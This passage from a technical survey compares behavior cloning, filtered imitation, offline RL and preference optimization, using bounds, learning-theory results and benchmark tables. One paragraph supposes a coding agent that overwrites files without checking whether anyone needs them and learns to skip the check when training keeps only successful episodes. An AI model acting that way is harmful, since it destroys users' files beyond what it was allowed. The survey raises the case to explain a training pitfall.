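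Choosing the arm with the highest average reward can fail even when the best arm makes up more than 90% of the record, because an arm pulled only once has a perfect average if that pull happened to be rewarded. For any record length of 500 pulls or more, there is a machine on which the arm chosen this way gives, on average, almost 0.3 less reward than the best arm.

*Pessimism* fixes this by subtracting a penalty from each average, which is larger the fewer times the arm appears:

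score(a) = average reward of a − √( log(2|A|/δ) / (2N(a)) )

Here |A| is the number of arms, N(a) is the number of times arm a appears in the record, and δ is the chance of error the learner accepts. With ten arms and δ = 1/1000, the penalty is about 2.23/√N(a). An arm with a single lucky pull then scores 1 − 2.23 = −1.23, while the steady arm scores 0.50 − 0.07 = 0.43 after 950 pulls. The loss under this rule shrinks like √(C*/N), where N is the total number of pulls.

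Imitation ignores the rewards and chooses the most common arm. This works far better than pessimism when the best arm makes up more than half of the record. For example, if 80 of 100 pulls are on the best arm, C* is 1.25 and the bound on the loss is about e⁻²², compared with about 0.11 for pessimism before constants and log factors. If the best arm makes up less than half, imitation can fail completely, but pessimism's bound still shrinks at the same rate as the record grows. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single setting of pessimism's penalty is optimal in both situations.

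With two or more states and one decision in each, this conflict goes away. The pessimistic rule loses at most about √(|S|(C*−1)/N) + |S|/N, where |S| is the number of states, and no method has a better worst case. At C* = 1 the bound reduces to |S|/N, which cloning also achieves. The rule doesn't require knowing C* in advance. Single-turn answering has the same form if each prompt counts as a state and each complete answer as an action, although this tabular analysis treats prompts as unrelated.

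### Bounds for long episodes

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, extended the comparison to episodes of many steps with a return of at most 1, as in a task that either succeeds or fails. Their version of behavior cloning copies the action frequencies in the data and acts at random in states that the data don't contain. Their *conservative* offline RL method works backward from later states to estimate what each action will eventually earn, and subtracts a penalty for rarely tried actions along the way. Leaving out constants and log factors, the suboptimality is at most

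cloning: (C* − 1)H/2 + |S|H/N

conservative offline RL: √(C*|S|H/N) + C*|S|H/N

where N is now the number of recorded steps. With 50 states and a horizon of 100, the bounds are:

| C* | Recorded steps | Cloning | Conservative offline RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.005 | 0.076 |
| 1.01 | 1,000,000 | 0.505 | 0.076 |
| 1.01 | 100,000,000 | 0.500 | 0.007 |

A C* of 1.01 allows about 1% of the recorded steps to depart from the best policy. In a 100-step episode, that is about one departure, which in the worst case is enough to ruin the episode. A cloned policy keeps departing at the recorded rate however much data it is trained on, so the first term of its bound doesn't shrink with N. With a million steps, the two bounds cross at a C* of only about 1.0014.

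These figures are upper bounds on the worst-case loss, not measured errors. Cloning loses almost nothing at C* = 1.01 if the departures in the data are harmless. The two bounds can't show by themselves that one method beats the other on a given task, but they do show which method's guarantee improves as the amount of flawed data grows.

### Perfect demonstrations and critical states

Kumar and colleagues also prove that, even with perfect demonstrations (C* = 1), every learning method loses at least about |S|H/N on some problem. The loss comes from states the demonstrations never reached. The data contain neither expert actions nor rewards for those states, so offline RL has to guess there, just as cloning does. Cloning already matches this lower bound up to log factors, and improving on the bound requires further assumptions about the problem.

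C* can exceed 1 even when the expert never makes a mistake. For example, a robot in use may start from different positions than it did in the demonstrations, so it needs some of the recorded moves more often than they appear there.

Rewards can also help if few states are *critical*. In a non-critical state, many actions have an eventual return within ε/H of the best action's, for some small ε, and the others are clearly worse. A robot crossing a wide hall can head in many directions and still reach its goal, but in a narrow doorway it needs the right one. In the hall, offline RL can use the rewards to find any one of the good directions, whereas cloning imitates the recorded mixture, including its occasional bad choices. In the proof, the chance that offline RL chooses badly in a non-critical state falls exponentially with the number of visits, while for cloning it falls only like 1/N. If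 an episode contains about one critical step on average, offline RL does at least as well as cloning. The argument doesn't apply to a walk along a cliff edge, where every step is critical.

The formal theorem assumes that every action appears several times in every state, but also that C* is at most 1 + 1/N, which allows only about one non-optimal action in the whole dataset. Real data could hardly meet both conditions, so the theorem explains how rewards might help with expert data but doesn't guarantee that they do.

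### When flawed data cover more

Bad episodes can show a learner what happens in states that an expert seldom visits. Suppose an expert always walks straight to a goal, but the ground is slippery. A policy cloned from the expert will eventually slide off the path, where it has no data about what to do. Failed attempts that start from points on the expert's path show which actions lead to failure, and offline RL can learn to avoid those actions.

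Kumar and colleagues express this as a coverage condition. For some small number b, any state-action pair that makes up at least b/H of the best policy's steps must make up at least b of the data. Under this condition, the bound for conservative offline RL grows with √H, while the bound for cloning grows with H even on perfect data. They conclude that in long tasks, offline RL on noisy data can beat cloning on an equal amount of expert data.

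That conclusion describes how the bounds grow with H but gives little information about their size. To get √H, the paper sets b to about √H/N. The bound then no longer shrinks as N grows, and it exceeds 1, the highest possible return. In the example with 50 states and a million steps, choosing b = 0.01 gives a bound of about 0.21, compared with 0.005 for cloning perfect data. The paper's experiments with games and simulated robots are better evidence for the claim.

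The additional data also don't have to be bad. Expert demonstrations of how to recover from the same off-path states would fill the same gap, and cloning could use them. But flawed episodes are often much easier to collect. Developers can perturb a vehicle's recorded position, run a noisy script, or save the runs from tests of a cloned policy that they were going to do anyway.

### What a filter on total return can and can't do

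Kumar and colleagues point out that filtering lowers C* if it removes flawed episodes, but keeping a share α of the data leaves only αN samples, which raises the second term of cloning's bound to |S|H/(αN). Suppose keeping the best tenth lowers C* from 1.01 to 1.001. In the example with a million steps, the bound falls from 0.505 for cloning everything to 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10, slightly worse than the 0.076 for offline RL. If the data were perfect to begin with, filtering would only discard useful examples.

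Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) give a more direct guarantee for top-percentage cloning in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* Suppose an action in a given state always has the same result, the state includes the reward earned so far, and the retained episodes cover every starting point. With unlimited data, the cloned policy then earns at least the return required to pass the filter. So in a deterministic task, filtered imitation can match the best episodes in the data if there are enough of them.

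The recorded data may not contain enough good episodes to imitate. For example, suppose a task has 20 steps, each with a right action worth one point and a wrong action worth nothing, and the recorded policy chooses between them at random. Only about one episode in a million is right throughout. A filter that keeps episodes with 13 points or more retains 13% of them, and those episodes take the right action on 68% of steps on average. A policy trained to imitate them still makes about six mistakes per episode.

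Yet a thousand unfiltered episodes are enough to identify the right action at every step. Episodes with the right action at a given step average 10.5 points, and those with the wrong one average 9.5. This comparison uses the low-scoring episodes as much as the high-scoring ones.

*Return-conditioned* learning also uses low-scoring episodes, but without pushing the model away from them. It trains a policy on every episode with the return as an additional input, then requests a high return when the policy is in use, as in Decision Transformer. What the policy learns from poor episodes may also help it when the requested return is high. But Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic task with four states in which this method needs on the order of 10^(H/2) samples to improve on the recorded policy, because the returns worth requesting almost never occur in the data.

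### Stitching

Sometimes the good parts of a solution lie in different episodes. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example with two groups of recorded episodes. Episodes in the first group start at A, go to a junction half the time, and always take the wrong turn there. Episodes in the second group start at B and take the right turn at the same junction, which earns a reward of 1.

A policy that starts at A should go to the junction and take the right turn. Both moves are in the data, but no episode from A earned a reward, so a filter on return removes all of those episodes and the clone has no example to copy at A. *Dynamic programming*, which most offline RL methods use, finds the route by working backward. The right turn makes the junction worth 1, so going from A to the junction is also worth 1. Researchers call this *stitching*. Longer routes can take many rounds of improvement,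 and Kumar and colleagues prove that the advantage of many rounds over one grows as long as each round still finds clearly better actions.

Methods that can stitch in theory don't always do so in practice. Brandfonbrener and colleagues built a simulated version in which a point moves around a wall. A return-conditioned policy reached the goal when the usual first move led toward the useful episodes. It failed after they added a third group of episodes that started in a different direction, and one of the two dynamic-programming methods also did poorly.

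An algorithm can stitch two episodes together only where they share a state. In text, the state is everything written so far, so two separately written solutions to a problem share states only up to the first token where they differ. To combine the good half of one with the good half of the other, a model has to identify when two differently worded passages have reached the same point in the argument.

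### Luck

Filtering by return can also select the wrong action when outcomes are partly random. Suppose a safe action always pays 0.6, while a gamble pays 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing. Of 1,000 recorded episodes, half took the safe action and half gambled, with 150 wins and 350 losses. The result of cloning depends on how strict the filter is:

| Episodes kept | Share that gambled | Average return of the clone |
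|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 0.45 |
| Best 65% | 23% | 0.53 |
| Best 15% | 100% | 0.30 |

The mild filter removes only the losses, which improves the clone. The strict filter keeps only the wins, so the clone learns to always gamble and does worse than if it had copied the whole record. Sampling from that clone and filtering again would not fix the problem, because the clone never tries the safe action.

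Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, use a similar example to show that no amount of data solves this problem. One action always pays 1, the other two are gambles, and the recorded policy chooses each a third of the time. A policy cloned from the episodes that paid exactly 1 still takes one of the gambles a third of the time. That gamble always wins in the filtered data because the filter removed every loss. It actually loses 2.5 on average, so the clone's average return is −0.17.

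Their remedy, ESPER, groups episodes by what the agent did, not by how the chance events turned out. It gives each episode the average return of its group, then trains a return-conditioned policy on those averages. In Connect Four against an opponent that plays partly at random, ESPER scored 0.99 out of 1, compared with 0.80 for ordinary return-conditioning and 0.61 for a conservative offline RL method. ESPER is still imitation and has no negative gradient, but it needs the losing episodes because they lower the average return of the gambles, so that the winning gambles no longer look like good examples.

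Luck of this kind matters little when a language model writes a single answer and a fixed program grades it, because an answer that passed once will pass again. Adding a token to a text always produces the same longer text, so Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) can treat a whole answer as one action in *The Importance of Online Data*. Some luck can still enter when people or reward models do the grading, since people disagree and reward models make errors.

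Tasks with several turns also depend on users' replies, search results and the behavior of other programs. Paster and colleagues give conversation as an example of a random environment. Suppose a coding agent sometimes overwrites files without checking whether anyone needs them, and nine times out of ten this does no harm. Filtering by success keeps the nine harmless episodes, so the model learns to skip the check. To learn that skipping it isn't worth the risk, the model needs to train on the harmful episode too, or with a grader that judges the decision separately from its outcome.

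### Does a long horizon count against cloning?

The factor H in the cloning bounds reflects an old worry about imitation: one mistake leads to an unfamiliar state, where further mistakes are more likely. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) gives a more favorable analysis. It proves that cloning with log loss, the loss that developers normally use to train language models, can succeed with a number of demonstrations that doesn't depend on the horizon. For an expert who always chooses the same action in the same state, and returns of at most 1, the loss is at most on the order of

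log|Π| / n

where n is the number of demonstrated episodes and |Π| is the number of different policies that the learner considers.

This result is closer to Kumar and colleagues' bound for perfect data than it first appears. Their N counts steps. A million steps in episodes of about 100 make n = 10,000 episodes, so |S|H/N becomes |S|/n, or 0.005 in the example, which doesn't depend on the horizon. A table with |S| states and |A| actions allows |A|^|S| deterministic policies, so log|Π| equals |S| log|A|, which leads to nearly the same bound. The bound would depend on the horizon if the policy needed separate rules for each step, because log|Π| would then be H times as large, but a language model uses the same parameters at every position.

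The log-loss result requires that the learner's set of policies include the expert and not be too large, but it doesn't depend on the number of states, so it can apply to neural networks. The bound from Kumar and colleagues contains a term for flaws in the data, (C* − 1)H/2, which has no counterpart in the log-loss result because that result measures loss relative to whoever gave the demonstrations. In filtered imitation, the "expert" is whatever policy the retained outputs reflect, including any lucky gambles and wrong steps that passed the filter. Cloning can learn such a policy efficiently over a long horizon and still inherit all its flaws.

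### Coverage in preference learning

Contrastive training on stored preference pairs needs broader coverage than cloning does. Song and colleagues compare DPO with online RL that trains a reward model on the same pairs, then samples from the policy and applies a KL penalty to those samples. In their terms, *global coverage* means that, for some number C, no policy could make any answer more than C times as likely as π_ref does. *Local coverage* requires this only of policies within a given KL divergence of π_ref.

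Global coverage is unrealistic for text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible 100-token answers. The least likely one has a probability of at most 1 in 10^470, so C must be at least 10^470. Local coverage is a weaker condition, but it can also fail badly. In principle, a policy with a KL divergence of only 5 from π_ref could make an answer 22,000 times as likely, raising its probability to one half.

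Song and colleagues prove that DPO has no guarantee without global coverage, while local coverage is enough for online RL. In their counterexample, there are three possible answers, and π_ref produces only the first two. The best policy divides all its probability between those two. If DPO learns rewards that are 0.01 too low for both answers, with β = 0.1, each answer's probability is e^(−0.01/0.1), or about 90%, of what it should be. The missing 10% goes to the third answer, which appears in no pair. The DPO loss does not change, because the gap between the first two answers' rewards is the same.

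This failure would show up in online RL, because the policy would start to produce the third answer and the KL penalty would rise. Filtered imitation also avoids it, since its loss rises whenever the retained answers lose probability, no matter which other answers gain it.

In the counterexample, the KL penalty is infinite because π_ref never gives the third answer. Real language models give every answer some probability, so the penalty would be finite, though possibly very large. The proof also shows only that the DPO loss allows such a policy, not that training will find it. The likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues observed is evidence that training can move in this direction.

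A fall in the probability of both answers in a pair can be desirable if neither is the best possible answer and the model generalizes well, because the probability should then shift to a better answer outside the data. Song and colleagues show that without such generalization, the probability may shift to a worse answer. Their method, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), trains on the stored pairs as DPO does and adds a KL penalty estimated from fresh, ungraded samples. It outperformed DPO on summarization and chat tests. Since HyPO collects no new preferences, these results suggest that part of the advantage of online RL comes from using fresh samples to check how far the policy has moved, not only from grading new answers.

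*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) changes the penalty without any fresh sampling. Its method, chi-squared preference optimization, replaces log u with u + log u in the DPO loss, where u is again the ratio π/π_ref. The added term penalizes large increases in probability much more heavily. Suppose one answer deserves a reward 1 higher than another whose probability hasn't changed, and β is 0.1. The DPO loss is lowest when the better answer becomes about 22,000 times as likely, compared with about 9 times for the new loss.

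This is a form of pessimism, because the policy can't put much probability on an answer that π_ref rarely gives. The resulting bound depends mainly on how well the data cover one good policy, which is also what C* measures, so contrastive training on stored pairs doesn't inherently need global coverage. It still needs good answers in the data. If the pairs contain none, the stronger penalty can keep the policy away from answers that nobody has compared, but it can't identify which of those answers would have been better.

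## What learning theory proves about correct examples alone

A learner that sees only correct examples may never learn which outputs are incorrect. Learning theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s, at first in models with unlimited data and computing time, where a shortage of either can't explain a failure. In these models, correct examples alone are usually not enough to find the exact boundary between correct and incorrect outputs, but surprisingly often they are enough to produce correct outputs the learner has never seen.

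### Overgeneralizing without a counterexample

E. Mark Gold's *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967) treats a language as a set of strings. The learner knows a list of candidate languages, one of which is the target, and reads an endless stream of the target's strings, in which each one eventually appears. After each string, it guesses which candidate is the target. It succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes. Gold wanted a minimal model of how infants acquire grammar, and assumed that they hear only valid sentences. *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) notes that this assumption is now contentious, since some psycholinguists argue that parents give children negative examples.

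A family of number sets shows the difficulty. For n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, let Fₙ contain every integer from −n upward. One more candidate, Z, contains all the integers. If the target is F₅ and the learner guesses Z, it has overgeneralized, and no positive example will contradict the guess, because every member of F₅ is also in Z. A cautious learner could instead guess the smallest candidate that contains all the examples so far. This works for every Fₙ, but if the target is Z, lower numbers keep appearing and the learner never stops changing its guess.

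No cleverer rule solves the problem. An adversary can show 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses F₀, then show −1 and continue upward until the learner guesses F₁, then show −2, and so on. If the learner never guesses the set for some stage, it has failed on that set. If it guesses every set in turn, the full stream contains every integer and is therefore a valid presentation of Z, but the learner fails on Z because it changes its guess infinitely often.

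Labelled negatives remove the obstacle because a single one rules out Z, which no number of positives could do. The learner can guess Z until a number arrives labelled "outside", then guess the set that begins just above the highest such number so far. Gold proved that when every string is labelled as inside or outside the target, a learner can identify the target in any countable list of candidates (one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on). With positives alone, identification fails for any collection that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one, as *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) recounts.

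In 1980 Dana Angluin found the exact condition under which positive examples are enough. Each candidate must have a *tell-tale*, a finite set of its members that no smaller candidate inside it fully contains. The number −5 is a tell-tale for F₅, since any candidate that contains −5 contains all of F₅. Z has no tell-tale, because any finite set of integers fits inside some Fₙ. The cautious learner succeeds if Z is removed from the list. It also succeeds when the candidates are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, where it can guess the multiples of the examples' greatest common divisor.

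*Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that sees pairs with exactly one correct member but doesn't know which. On clean data, such pairs identify strictly fewer collections of candidates than correct examples do. Suppose there are two candidates, one consisting of a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, and the other of b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on. One correct example identifies the target, but the pairs (a₁, b₁), (a₂, b₂) and so on all fit both candidates, so the learner can never tell from them which is the target.

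When the data contains errors, pairs of one correct and one incorrect string can be better evidence than correct examples alone, even if the pairs don't show which string is correct. Suppose each candidate language contains every string except one. If a single positive example may be wrong, a stream of all strings fits every candidate. But every correct pair contains the missing string, so a learner can find it by counting, despite any finite number of wrong pairs. Preference pairs for DPO, unlike these pairs, are labelled to show which answer is better.

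### Valid outputs are easier than complete ones

In *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan relaxed the requirement so that the learner only has to produce, from some point on, new strings that belong to the target, without ever naming it. They proved that this is possible from positive examples alone for every countable collection of infinite languages. In the number example it is trivial, because every candidate contains 0 and all the positive integers, so the learner can output any of these that hasn't appeared yet.

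The learner may also make few mistakes along the way. Suppose two languages share exactly 1,000 strings, and the stream begins with those. The learner can safely produce shared strings until they run out. It then has to guess which language is the target and may be wrong once, but the next example shows which it is. Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026), in *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, prove that with N candidates, a learner can keep its total mistakes to log₂N, rounded down, which is nine for 1,000 candidates, even though nobody marks its outputs as right or wrong. *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) also lets the learner ask a few yes-or-no questions about the target. For a finite collection, its bound with f questions equals the worst bound for any subcollection with f fewer languages, so in the worst case each question helps about as much as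 removing one candidate.

If the target is Z, a learner that outputs only positive integers is valid but very limited. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) also require *breadth*, which means the learner can eventually produce every unseen string of the target. Their examples are random samples from an unknown distribution over the target language. They show that for most collections, no generator in a large class that includes next-token predictors can achieve both validity and breadth from positive examples alone. The reason goes back to Gold. If a generator's possible outputs are exactly the valid strings, and one can check what those outputs are, then one can use the generator to identify the target, and positive examples aren't enough to do that for most collections. With negative examples, a generator can achieve both validity and breadth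 for every countable collection.

This theorem is one way to understand why a model trained to avoid errors can become repetitive, but its definitions don't fit real models well. They count a model as invalid if it can produce any invalid string, and a language model gives every string at least a tiny probability. So the theorem doesn't settle whether a model can be wrong only one time in a million and still produce varied outputs, which would satisfy most developers.

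### Detecting errors

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) applies Gold's model to detecting false statements. The target K is the set of true statements, and G is the set of statements a language model can produce. A detector reads a stream of true statements, can check whether any given statement is in G, and must eventually decide correctly whether G contains anything outside K.

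They prove that, from true statements alone, this is possible exactly when the learner could identify K. If the detector can identify K, it can search through more and more statements for one that is in G but not in K. Conversely, if a working detector exists, the learner can run it on each candidate language as if that candidate were the model's output. Candidates that lack some true statement are ruled out when that statement appears in the stream. The detector eventually flags candidates that contain all of K and more, so the first candidate left is K.

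(The paper offers the sets of multiples as a collection where detection is impossible. That is a slip, because those sets have tell-tales. The theorem doesn't depend on the example.)

Detection is always possible with labelled false statements. A simple method is to report an error once a statement labelled "false" appears in G. This works because the labelled stream eventually contains every statement, including any error the model can make. The guarantee does not extend to a realistic number of labels, and Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many negative examples a detector needs.

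They regard the result as theoretical support for training on human feedback. The result supports using bad outputs somewhere in the process, but not specifically a negative gradient. Filtered imitation also relies on a grader, and a developer who trains that grader on good and bad outputs has already used the bad ones, even if the policy is trained only on outputs that pass.

Karbasi and colleagues also argue that their simplifications strengthen the impossibility result, since real detectors have limited computing power and noisy data. But one simplification weakens it, because a detector in their model has to work for every candidate K, however strange, whereas a pretrained model starts with a strong prior about which statements tend to be true together.

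Filtered imitation also differs from Gold's setting in that the correct examples come from a known source, the model itself. Suppose the model gives a particular answer to a prompt once in 1,000 attempts, and half of all its attempts pass the grader. If that answer were correct, it would make up 2 in 1,000 of the retained outputs, and the chance of collecting 5,000 retained outputs without it would be about 1 in 22,000. Its absence is therefore good evidence that it is wrong. This inference isn't possible in Gold's setting, where the stream may present strings in any order and at any frequency. In the random version, the distribution is unknown, so a missing string may just be rare. Positives sampled from the model thus contain indirect information about its common errors, but a single copy of the answer labelled as wrong would have provided the same information.

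### From unlimited data to finite samples

Allowing a small error rate makes some problems easier to learn from finite data. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers trained on random positives and tested on both positives and negatives. The standard method is to accept only the points that every candidate classifier consistent with the data accepts. If the target is an interval on a line, the method accepts everything from the lowest example to the highest, which soon covers nearly all of the target.

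The method fails when the target is one side of a straight line in the plane, even though this class is among the easiest to learn from positive and negative examples together. With positive examples alone, the points that belong to every consistent candidate form a polygon around the examples, and polygons can have so many corners that no fixed number of examples guarantees a good fit. In general, the method can learn from positive examples alone exactly when the intersections of candidates are simple enough to learn, meaning that their VC dimension (a standard measure of complexity) is finite. Choosing any one candidate that fits the data is safe with both kinds of examples but can fail with positive examples alone, because the candidate may be far too broad.

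Sometimes a learner can make its own negatives. *PAC Learning to Sample* (Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis, 2026) gives an algorithm for sampling evenly from an unknown set of n-bit strings, given random members of it. The algorithm fits an initial guess to these positives and draws random strings from that guess. If the guess is much larger than the target set, nearly all of those strings lie outside the target, so the algorithm can treat them as negatives without a grader. It fits a new candidate to the real positives and artificial negatives, keeps only the overlap with earlier guesses, and repeats. Each round at least halves the size of the guess, so n rounds are enough to bring it near the target's size. A further procedure removes most of the remaining errors.

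The number of overlapping candidates depends on how many negatives the underlying learner needs. If the learner still works after an adversary randomly deletes all but a share p of its negatives, about n/log(1/p) candidates suffice. This sampler assumes that all valid strings are equally likely and that the algorithm can sample efficiently from overlaps of candidates, neither of which holds for text. With a pretrained model that is often right, the labelling trick would also label many correct answers as negatives.

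### Many correct answers, one demonstration

Fine-tuning data usually give one correct answer per prompt, although there may be millions of others. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies what a learner can do with such data. It assumes that the learner knows a list R of candidate reward functions, each specifying the correct answers to every prompt. One of these functions is the true one, and the demonstrator always gives an answer that is correct under it. The demonstrator may choose among the correct answers in any way.

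Ordinary fine-tuning uses *maximum likelihood*, which looks for the policy, among those the model can represent, that gives the demonstrations the highest probability. This can fail even with only two candidates for the function that determines which answers are correct. Suppose one accepts only 0 for every prompt, and the other accepts both 0 and 1. The first is the true one, so every demonstration is a 0. Suppose also that the allowed policies are exactly those that give only answers accepted by one of the two functions. One such policy answers 0 to every training prompt and 1 to every other prompt. It fits the data perfectly but is wrong on every new prompt. A learner designed for correctness would always answer 0, which both functions accept.

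A smaller set of policies doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the learner considers only policies that choose with equal probability among the answers a candidate function accepts. For one prompt, the true function accepts 11 answers, a false one accepts 10, and only one answer is on both lists. If the demonstrator always gives that shared answer, the false function's policy gives it a probability of 1/10, while the true function's policy gives it 1/11. Maximum likelihood therefore chooses the false function and is right 10% of the time, however many demonstrations it gets. Copying the demonstrated answer would always be right.

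Joshi and colleagues' own learner gives each candidate function a weight of 1. For each new prompt, it outputs the answer with the largest total weight behind it, then sees a demonstration and updates the weights:

- A function that rejects the demonstration drops to zero.
- A function that accepts the demonstration but rejects the learner's answer doubles.
- A function that accepts both keeps its weight.

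The total weight never rises, because the learner chose the answer with the most weight behind it. The functions that accept only the demonstration double in weight, but together they weighed no more than the functions that accept only the learner's answer, which drop to zero. Each mistake doubles the true function's weight. Since the total began at |R|, the learner can make at most log₂|R| mistakes, or 19 for a million candidates. A plain majority vote among the functions that fit the data can make nearly half a million mistakes on some sets of that size. For random prompts, the learner reaches an error rate of ε after on the order of log|R|/ε demonstrations.

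The demonstrations in these examples contained enough information, but training by maximum likelihood did not make use of it. A poor result from fine-tuning on correct answers therefore does not prove that the data needed negatives. Wu and colleagues, and separately Qin and Springenberg, got gains by reweighting positive examples, which fits this explanation. The successful update compares the demonstration with the learner's own answer, much as a contrastive method does, although nobody has graded that answer.

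The guarantee is far from practical for language models. The learner has to keep a weight for every candidate function, and Joshi and colleagues suggest thinking of each setting of a neural network's parameters as one candidate. With a billion 32-bit parameters, the mistake bound is 32 billion. The failures of maximum likelihood are just as artificial, since they rely on policies that treat unseen prompts arbitrarily, while a pretrained network tends to treat similar prompts alike. (The log-loss guarantee for behavior cloning avoids these failures by assuming a small set of policies that includes the demonstrator's.)

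### When the demonstrations leave something out

A long or infinite list of candidates can make demonstrations uninformative. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three possible answers to each prompt. In one kind of world, answer 1 is always correct, and so is either 2 or 3, depending on the prompt. In the other kind, 2 and 3 are always correct and 1 never is. If the demonstrator never gives answer 1, the resulting mixture of 2s and 3s fits both kinds of world. A learner that answers 1 may then be wrong every time, and one that sticks to 2 and 3 may be wrong on about half of new prompts.

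The learner needs only one grade to solve the problem. It tries answer 1 on any prompt, and if the grader accepts it, answer 1 is correct on every prompt; otherwise, answer 2 is. This is consistent with Joshi and colleagues' bound of log₂|R| mistakes, because there is a separate candidate function for every way of assigning 2 or 3 to the prompts. With 100 prompts, there are more than 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, so the bound allows a mistake on every prompt.

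Here a negative grade provides information that no number of this demonstrator's answers could supply. But a single demonstration of answer 1 would also have settled the question, so the failure comes as much from what the demonstrator leaves out as from the lack of negative grades.

Even where demonstrations suffice, learning can take far more of them than right-or-wrong grades. If each prompt has at most ℓ correct answers, reaching an error of ε on some problems takes on the order of 1/ε^ℓ demonstrations but only about 1/ε grades. With three correct answers and a 1% error target, that is 10,000 times as many demonstrations as grades, ignoring constants and logarithms. The analysis requires a fixed limit on the number of correct answers, which open-ended text doesn't have.

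Demonstrators also make mistakes. In *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, Chakraborty and Ma (2026) consider one prompt with two possible answers, where the demonstrator gives the correct one with probability 1/2 + 2ε. With ε = 1%, 52% of the demonstrations are correct. To do nearly as well as the demonstrator, a learner that returns one answer needs on the order of 1/ε², or 10,000, demonstrations to detect this small majority. A learner that may return two answers, and is counted as right if either is correct, needs no demonstrations because it can return both. Across all problems in their model, allowing two or more answers lowers the worst-case number of demonstrations needed from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε.

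That is a reason to expect imitation to look better on pass@k than on single answers when the demonstrations are flawed, because the learner only has to include a correct answer, not recognize it. In the two-answer example, the learner could identify the correct answer from a single reliable grade, but the theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes no reward feedback.

### Noisy experts and long answers

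Small errors can accumulate over a long answer. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models an expert who follows a good policy at each step with probability 1−η and otherwise acts according to some noise distribution. The number of recorded episodes needed to match the good policy from recordings alone can grow like (1−η)^(−H), where H is the number of steps. With 1% noise and 1,000 steps, that factor is about 23,000. This worst-case growth applies to any offline method, even one that knows the noise exactly. The guarantee for clean demonstrations, by contrast, is horizon-free.

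The learner does much better if it acts for itself and asks the noisy expert what to do in each state it reaches. An error in the expert's advice then affects one label but doesn't change which state comes next, so the learner can still gather information about later steps. The number of rounds required generally grows with H². If the good policy is deterministic, the noise isn't too heavy, and no single wrong action gets too much of it, the number doesn't depend on H, even when the learner doesn't know the noise.

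The feedback in this result consists of suggested actions, not labels for bad outputs, so the result is evidence for training on the learner's own states but doesn't show that the learner needs negatives. The offline learner also has no grader. A verifier could remove the noisy episodes, but if any error ruins an answer, only about 1 in 23,000 episodes in the example would pass, so the number of episodes to sample would still grow exponentially.

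Sriraman and colleagues tested the idea on adding 31 numbers modulo 7, with written intermediate steps. The expert made an error with probability 0.2 at each token, and everything after its first error was noise. Two versions of their method, which trains the student on the expert's advice about the student's own most likely outputs, reached perfect accuracy. The student learned nothing useful from supervised fine-tuning on the expert's outputs, even after more than a million expert interactions. It also learned nothing useful from standard on-policy distillation, in which the student samples its outputs at random and the expert then scores them.

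They also trained a 270-million-parameter Gemma model on grade-school mathematics with a one-billion-parameter teacher. When they made the teacher's sampling so random that it solved no problems, only one version of their method made progress. With the teacher at its normal setting, all the on-policy methods beat supervised fine-tuning, so expert noise can't fully explain their advantage. The student was smaller than the teacher and may have been unable to copy it exactly. The theory excludes this possibility by assuming that the learner can represent the expert's policy.

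## Experiments in games and robotics

In simulated robotics and video games, researchers can control the reward, the proportion of good and bad episodes in the data, and the situations those episodes cover. In these tests, filtered imitation usually did well when the data contained many good episodes. When good episodes were rare, methods that also learned from bad ones tended to do better, though how well the methods were tuned could reverse the result.

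Most of the offline RL methods in these tests use bad episodes indirectly. They train a *value function* on all the recordings to estimate how much reward will follow an action in a given state, then train a policy to prefer actions with high estimates. The experiments therefore show whether bad data contain useful information, but they rarely test a negative gradient.

### Keeping the best tenth

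The public benchmark D4RL supplies fixed recordings of simulated tasks and scores policies on a scale where 0 is random and 100 is expert. Its "medium" data come from a partly trained policy that scores about a third as high as an expert. The "medium-replay" data come from an agent's training up to that level, and the "medium-expert" data are half medium and half expert.

*Decision Transformer* found that, across eight medium and medium-replay datasets, cloning all the data gave an average score of 39.5, while cloning only the top 10% gave 56.7. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a standard offline RL method that lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the data, averaged only 43.5. These results made it seem that a simple filter could replace the value function.

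But the CQL scores came from an earlier publication, which had used a version of the datasets with known problems. Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021), in *RvS*, ran the methods on the corrected data. For the three running robots on medium-replay data, their filtered cloning averaged 59.7, almost the same as the 60.6 in *Decision Transformer*, while CQL rose from 40.5 to 77.1. Their averages for the same robots on all four kinds of data were:

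| Data | Cloning everything | Cloning the top 10% | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.9 | 2.6 | 10.1 |
| Medium | 56.9 | 58.1 | 65.5 |
| Medium-replay | 26.9 | 59.7 | 77.1 |
| Medium-expert | 71.7 | 104.3 | 99.1 |

Filtering performs better only on the medium-expert data, which contains more than enough expert play to fill the top tenth. In the random data, even the best tenth is hardly worth imitating.

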